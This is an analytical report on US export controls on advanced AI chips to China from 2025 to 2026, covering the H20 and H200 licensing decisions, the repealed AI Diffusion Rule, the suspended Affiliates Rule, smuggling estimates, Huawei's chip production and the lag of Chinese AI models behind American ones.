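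Eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia decided to make cloud companies abroad install its location software. The Megaspeed scandal was reason enough, but the software would also help Nvidia support license applications. The obvious things for cloud companies to dispute are the 12,000,000 limit and the way BIS adds up linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests both as subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Advocates of stricter controls may well ask for a lower limit or a narrower recommender exception. BIS can change the rule in response to comments, but the rule applies in the meantime.

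As of December 9 the rule had been in force for 20 days, too short to measure any results. The February deadline will give a first indication if BIS publishes how many data centers applied and what it decided. Trade figures for 2027 should show whether server shipments have shifted from the five countries to places like India. Rented computing doesn't appear in customs data, so what ByteDance and Alibaba spend on data centers abroad may be more useful evidence.

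## What happens when controls are loosened, suspended or reversed?

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls, but the US government had spent much of the previous year and a half loosening them. It dropped a worldwide licensing scheme two days before companies had to comply, suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after six weeks, and agreed to license sales to China of two chips it had been blocking.

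| Control | Introduced | Loosened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | BIS decided not to enforce it |
| License requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | July and August 2025 | officials agreed to grant licenses |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | BIS suspended it |
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 | October 2022 | January 2026 | BIS moved to case-by-case review |

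### The H20 comes and goes

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and forecast about $8 billion in lost sales between May and July. In mid-July the company said officials had promised to grant licenses. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its revenue from the chip.

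By then Chinese officials were themselves discouraging purchases of the H20. They questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors and urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October. The ban may have hardened Beijing's attitude, but officials had already been nudging companies toward domestic chips in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick probably made matters worse in July when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

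### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the ban. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. Singh's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) adds that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May, about a month after the ban.

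The ban may have sent buyers to the black market. Epoch AI believes it gave people more reason to smuggle, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reports that the trade slowed once Nvidia announced that H20 licenses were coming.

But the timing is weak evidence. Sending the B200 to China was already illegal before April, and Nvidia had only recently begun shipping it in large numbers, so B200 smuggling would probably have grown that spring anyway. There is no comparable figure for the three months before the ban. The quiet period had lasted only about ten days when the report came out.

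Prices also don't fully fit the claim that a lack of H20s drove buyers to smugglers. In July an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) in China, about 50% more than in the United States. By late 2025 the premium on the newer B300 server was only about 14%, although hardly any H20s were entering China. If the claim were right, the premium should have stayed high. The comparison is only suggestive because the servers are different models.

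Even if the ban did increase smuggling, it may still have reduced China's total supply of computing power:

net loss of computing power = legal chips blocked − extra chips smuggled because of the ban

At $12,000 to $15,000 each, the $8 billion in lost sales would have been about 530,000 to 670,000 H20s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so the ban removed roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in three months. The $1 billion in smuggled chips would have been about 41,000 to 48,000 H100-equivalents if they were all B200s.

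The newspaper's figure is a minimum. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025 averages 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The ban would have backfired only if it caused at least two-thirds of that, which seems unlikely given how much smuggling was already happening before April. But H100-equivalents understate the H20's value for running finished models, because they don't account for its fast memory.

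The episode shows that smugglers could sell Nvidia's newest servers at scale within months of their release. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need monthly sales or prices for the same server before April, during the ban and after July.

### What the H200 rule allows

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's rule followed on January 15, 2026, and set limits on TPP and on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

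| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | under 21,000 | under 6,500 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

A seller must also show that exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. BIS caps the number of chips as well:

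maximum shipped to China and Macau = 50% × number shipped to customers in the United States

Nvidia could send China up to half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers. The cap applies to each product separately, so a chip made only for China, like the H20, would have a quota of zero. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Together these conditions stop designers from creating a special Chinese model just under the limits.

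The laboratory that does the required testing picks its own sample from each shipment, so an exporter cannot choose slower chips for the test. This is a good check on the hardware, but it cannot show who will use the chips in China.

BIS relies mainly on paperwork for this. The exporter lists the buyer's security measures and any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The Chinese buyer must screen its own cloud customers and keep out prohibited ones, such as military users. BIS says it will routinely check relevant claims, but its officers need Beijing's consent to inspect a data center in China. A buyer with military customers could leave them off the list. BIS expected about 100 extra license applications a year, few enough for officials to investigate each buyer thoroughly if they could get independent information.

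The rule is also, oddly, stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou qualifies for case-by-case review, but the January rule kept a presumption of denial for sending them to Alibaba's site in Malaysia, even though American inspectors would probably have an easier time there.

Money may explain some of this. Trump's terms gave the government 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications, so the administration instead put a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan. Sending the chips through the United States for testing therefore also lets the government tax them.

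### One quarter of sales

For months the rule had almost no effect because Chinese customs officers held H200s at the border. Tom's Hardware reported that buyers with urgent needs turned to resellers, who offered H200 servers for about 50% more than the official Chinese price. Months after the approval, Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies.

Nvidia first shipped H200 chips to China in the summer (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, published in late August). On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China but had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). All the sales came in the latest quarter, and Nvidia left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast (Betz,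 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

If all the chips were H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia delivered between 80,000 and 96,000 of them. Their computing power would equal at least two-thirds of what was smuggled in an average quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The Chinese sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. China's share was about 13% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, before the H20 ban.

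The halt may be a better test of how legal sales affect smuggling than the H20 ban was. Nvidia introduced the H200 years ago, so the launch of a new product won't distort the results. If licensed sales had been replacing smuggled H200s, black-market prices should rise more in early 2027 for the H200 than for the B300, which was never legal to sell to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule would have divided countries into three groups.

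| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | few limits |
| Second | about 120 other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia | national caps, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and other embargoed countries, and Macau | presumption of denial |

The basic cap for a country in the second group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward it. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit for these at 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could apply for approval to build beyond the national caps if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

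The scheme would have made it much harder to send huge numbers of chips through one transit country. At the early 2025 rate, Malaysia would have imported about six times the basic cap for the whole period in a single year, though approved American cloud companies could have brought in many of those chips. Small orders were the obvious weakness. A smuggler with ten front companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year without any of them counting toward the national cap.

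Allies objected to being ranked. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first group and 17 in the second, even though they share a single market. Nvidia and other American companies complained that they would lose customers to Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft warned that countries in the second group would doubt that they could rely on American technology. The Trump administration adopted much of this criticism. When BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon reports.

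Companies had been due to comply from May 15, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In the Super Micro case, the $510 million worth of servers in the March charges allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, and their buyer was reportedly in Thailand, which belonged to the second group. The timing would fit a rush to ship before the deadline, but it would also fit one very large order that happened to go out then.

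BIS promised a replacement. Kessler called the new approach "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested at the time that new restrictions could also give Washington leverage in trade talks. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in late February 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule came only with the data center rule that November, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

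In the meantime, the old text remained in the regulations. Some of it restated earlier BIS guidance, and according to Morrison Foerster it was unclear which of those parts still applied. The repeal also removed a control on AI model weights but kept a license exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing.

The administration had good reasons to drop a scheme that treated Poland much like Malaysia. But it then took a year and a half to put new license requirements on the countries where smuggling was a known problem. BIS could have issued a short rule for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in the summer of 2025. That would have given officials a chance to refuse the shipments that Megaspeed kept receiving after Nvidia cut it off that June.

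### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Before then, a legally separate subsidiary could usually buy goods that its listed parent could not.

BIS added listed companies' stakes together, so the rule covered a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The rule also applied through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned 60% of a holding company that owned half of a chip buyer, the rule covered the buyer, even though the listed company's effective share was only 30%.

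China objected strongly. On October 9 it announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. The two presidents met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

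The Federal Register notice of the suspension says BIS would keep evaluating the security interests involved, and it scheduled the rule to return automatically. It does not argue that subsidiaries had become less of a risk. BIS estimated that the suspension would result in 245 fewer license applications in a year, less than 1% of its usual total. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because many sellers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a license.

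BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on November 9 China's Commerce Ministry extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organizations by two months, citing the eighth round of trade talks.

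As of December 9, the Affiliates Rule was still suspended. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, exporters will have to check who owns their customers starting in January. Careful companies have to pay to keep that screening ready for a rule that may never return, an expense that less careful competitors avoid.

### What did Washington get in return?

The administration can point to a gain from bargaining. In the spring of 2025 Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets threatened carmakers and arms manufacturers, and China eased them around the time Washington allowed H20 sales again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip". If a few months of H20 sales would do little for China's armed forces, allowing them in exchange for magnets could be sensible.

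The drawback of suspending a chip control after Beijing imposed rare-earth controls is that Beijing now has good reason to try the same tactic again. Washington showed some independence when it issued the data center rule a week after extending the truce. But the pause in Entity List additions in the first half of 2026 suggests that the talks were also holding back ordinary enforcement.

The argument about market share has been tested less. Lutnick's theory was that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software will buy less from Huawei. Beijing seems to take the theory seriously, since it has blocked or discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200. That makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes the policy less useful, because Washington cannot make China buy the chips. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, or may really have feared backdoors.

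Critics have the stronger argument on credibility. The Dutch government has to explain to ASML why it should give up Chinese orders while Nvidia seeks them, and defendants in Houston have used the H200 decision against their prosecutors. These problems would exist even if the H200 policy were right on its merits, but they would be smaller if Washington had explained why a chip it called dangerous in 2025 was safe enough to license in 2026. BIS justified the change as necessary to protect American leadership in AI, and limited the exports to chips already on sale in the United States. It did not publish an estimate of what 100,000 or 500,000 H200s would allow China to do.

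Mistakenly loosening controls is also harder to correct than mistakenly tightening them. If BIS refuses an H200 license and later reverses the decision, Nvidia can usually still make the sale, though it may have lost the customer to Huawei. If BIS approves the license, it can't get the chips back once they are in China.

If the government bargains with export controls, it would do better to negotiate over quantities than legal definitions. Under the H200 rule, BIS can approve more chips one month and fewer the next without affecting sellers elsewhere. Suspending the Affiliates Rule changes which customers are off limits to exporters around the world, and when the rule returns depends on the trade talks.

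## Have the controls held back AI in China?

Chinese AI developers can't buy as many advanced chips as they want, and they probably have much less computing power than they would without the controls. Their best models trail the best American ones. It is harder to show that the chip shortage causes the lag, because a company that can't buy chips in China may rent them in Malaysia or train a good model with fewer.

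### How much computing power does China have?

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate adds up four sources.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
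| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million, which puts China's share at about 14%, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar result from customs records. By its estimate, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The two results are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its world total and many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

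The figure for rented chips is the weakest of the four. It is well above the total for known deals because the simulation includes a multiplier for unreported ones. New deals have since appeared, including Tencent's agreement to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). If the processors are all Blackwell chips, that contract alone amounts to about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

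Researchers also disagree about where China's computing power comes from. One told Bloomberg that Chinese-made, lawfully imported and smuggled chips each supply roughly a third of it, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). ChinaTalk puts the Chinese-made share at half. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound, since researchers can verify only some of the systems.

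### What can China make itself?

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 chips will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. It will make a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power on paper.

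High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity, so Huawei has had to find memory wherever it could.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled from Samsung, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
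| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only one in six of Huawei's Ascend chips uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 to about half, so the chips with foreign memory supply roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing output. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

If Huawei then had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI breaks the difference into two parts:

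gap in computing output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

For 2026 the gap in computing power is about 200-fold, the product of a 73-fold gap in memory and a 2.7-fold gap in computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 it is about 100-fold. CXMT's expansion cuts the memory gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that the gap per gigabyte between them and Huawei's grows to 9-fold.

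Making the processors is difficult too. SMIC lacks the best lithography machines, and more of its chips have defects. In the simplest model, the share of working dies falls exponentially with their size:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area)

Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the company shrank them to about 400 for the 950. At a defect rate that leaves half of the larger dies working, about 66% of the smaller ones would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, but each has less room for computing circuits.

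*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, is more optimistic and predicts that China will catch up in advanced memory by 2028. Even if it does, Huawei could still lack enough of this memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China devotes 18 times as much factory capacity to it as at the end of 2026, but Huawei still produces only 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

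### Do developers feel the shortage?

Computing power is most useful for frontier training when one developer has a lot of it in one place. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of all the computing power ChinaTalk counted in China in the spring.

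Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also says that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, but adds that Chinese companies have adapted to scarcity. For example, they process many users' requests together and use separate machines to read a prompt and to write the answer.

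In November 2026 several companies reported or expected delays. Z.AI missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, and people familiar with the matter said the new data center rule could push the release into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. Tencent said its next model would be late. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028 and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips.

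Moonshot's forecast suggests that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the signal delay, but a training run takes place inside one data center, so the distance to Beijing matters little once the data has arrived.

But chips are only part of the problem. One of the people who spoke about Z.AI also blamed American safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two restrictions arriving together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the delays.

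### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023 the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Recent tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave similar results. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

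These figures are less precise than they look. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. The estimated lag depends on whether researchers compare the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above or just below it, or draw a smooth line through the scores.

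Other organizations express the gap as a percentage, and for most of 2026 it looked small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated 6% for June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

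A small percentage can hide a large difference if many of the tests are easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mathematics test where three leading American models scored between 97% and 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, while the three American models scored between 61% and 80%.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index widened from four points in January to 18 by December 8, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. But the top American score also rose by seven points in little more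 than a month, while the top Chinese score rose by one.

The November data center rule can't explain much of this, because developers would have done most of the training for these models before it took effect. A gap of 18 points also doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag in months. At the recent American pace, gaining 18 points would take less than four months, though the leaders surely took longer to gain these.

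Chinese developers may also be losing their price advantage. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Less efficient chips could contribute to GLM-5.4's higher cost, but so could needing many more steps per task.

### What would China have without the controls?

We can only estimate how much computing power China would have had if it had been free to buy Nvidia's chips after 2022. A simple method is to assume that it would have kept its earlier share of the market. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of the company's data center revenue. The same share of ChinaTalk's world total would be 4 million to 5 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, China has 30% to 45% less computing power than it would have had, even counting the chips it rents abroad.

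This probably overstates the effect. American companies began spending enormous sums on data centers after 2022, so China's share would likely have fallen anyway. But without the controls, Chinese companies would not have had to rent chips abroad or use chips with difficult software, so each H100-equivalent might have been more useful to them.

It is even harder to tell how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The lag has moved up and down since 2023 without growing steadily, which could mean that the controls had little effect on the best models, or that Chinese developers would have caught up by now with more chips. A chip shortage may affect how many customers a company can serve more than it affects the score of its best model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though competition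 and low prices in China must account for some of the gap.

Economic research offers more evidence about the cost to American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by more than the wider market would predict, a loss of $130 billion in their combined value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing then declined. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and the report found no sign that they moved supply chains to the United States or friendly countries. The study covers many kinds of goods, so it does not isolate AI chips, and it does not measure the effect on Chinese AI.

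Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which the H200 policy would reduce to 3.54-fold. This 6.7-fold reduction equals the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. The calculation therefore describes what Nvidia could offer for sale under each policy, regardless of how many chips Chinese customers bought.

The November 2026 rule may allow a better test. Researchers could compare developers that relied heavily on overseas data centers, such as Moonshot, with ones that used more Chinese hardware. If releases slowed much more at the developers that relied on overseas data centers, reduced access to chips would be a likely cause. Distillation limits would complicate the comparison only if they affected one group more than the other.

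### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls have taken sales from American companies and given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not win on their own. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software when Nvidia's worked better. Once the controls blocked Nvidia's best chips, developers had to try Huawei's software, and Huawei's engineers now learn from their complaints what to fix. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing, as better software attracts more developers, who find more problems to fix.

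Sales figures support some of this. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by advertised speed. The latest restrictions have given Beijing a further incentive to speed up chipmaking, according to experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

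Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Jensen Huang said its share had fallen to 50% by May 2025. American rules must explain much of that fall, because they had removed Nvidia's best products from the market and Beijing had not yet banned purchases of the rest. Nvidia sold no H20s in China from May to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Washington required a license for those sales for most of that period.

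Beijing is more responsible for what happened next. IFP reports that after Washington agreed to license the H20, Chinese regulators banned companies from buying it and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip with reduced performance. Chinese customs then held up the H200 for months. Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and might have restricted purchases even without the controls. The controls may also have taught it not to depend on American suppliers, as their critics could argue.

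China's government supported the industry long before the AI chip controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 identified hardware as a weak point, and large state investment followed. King's College London describes a more recent national fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies. Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls.

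That history weakens the claim that Washington created China's drive for self-sufficiency, but the controls may still have affected its speed. Nvidia still had nine-tenths of the market after the 2017 plan had been providing support for five years, so subsidies alone had not led many customers to switch.

But Chinese chipmakers now seem to have more demand than they can meet. China Money Network puts their 2026 supply at 3.5 million chips, including about a million made abroad, against demand for more than 5 million. Huawei gains little from another customer this year if it has no memory for another chip. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many it can make. The second effect appears stronger at present, but it may weaken in the 2030s if the extra revenue helps Chinese firms learn to make the tools.

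The computing power China would gain also weighs against selling it more American chips. One million H200s would have more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The lost sales cost Nvidia less than they would in a weak market. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so Nvidia can sell other buyers much of what it would have sent to China.

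### China with and without the smuggled chips

Smuggling increases China's computing power by:

increase = smuggled chips ÷ all other chips

The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for everything except smuggling, which total 1.36 million H100-equivalents of lawfully imported and Chinese-made chips, or 2.39 million including rented ones. To these, the table adds different estimates of the smuggled total through 2025, including Epoch AI's range.

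| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Total inside China | Increase | Total with rented chips | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 million | – | 2.39 million | – |
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 1.65 million | 21% | 2.68 million | 12% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 1.82 million | 33% | 2.84 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 2.02 million | 48% | 3.05 million | 28% |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | 2.96 million | 117% | 3.99 million | 67% |

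New computing capacity worldwide has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If China's total grew at that rate, the increases at Epoch AI's median would equal three to five months of growth. Perfect enforcement would not necessarily have added three to five months to the lag, because model quality depends on much more than the number of chips.

Smuggled chips matter more for training than the totals suggest. Nearly half of the computing power China imported legally came from H20s, which are poorly suited to training. By ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally amount to only about 217,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers brought in two to three times that much computing power, mostly in newer chips.

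Perfect enforcement would not have denied Chinese developers all of that computing power, because some buyers would have rented chips abroad instead. Few rules restricted such rentals until November 2026. If the new rule makes renting difficult, smuggled servers will be harder to replace.
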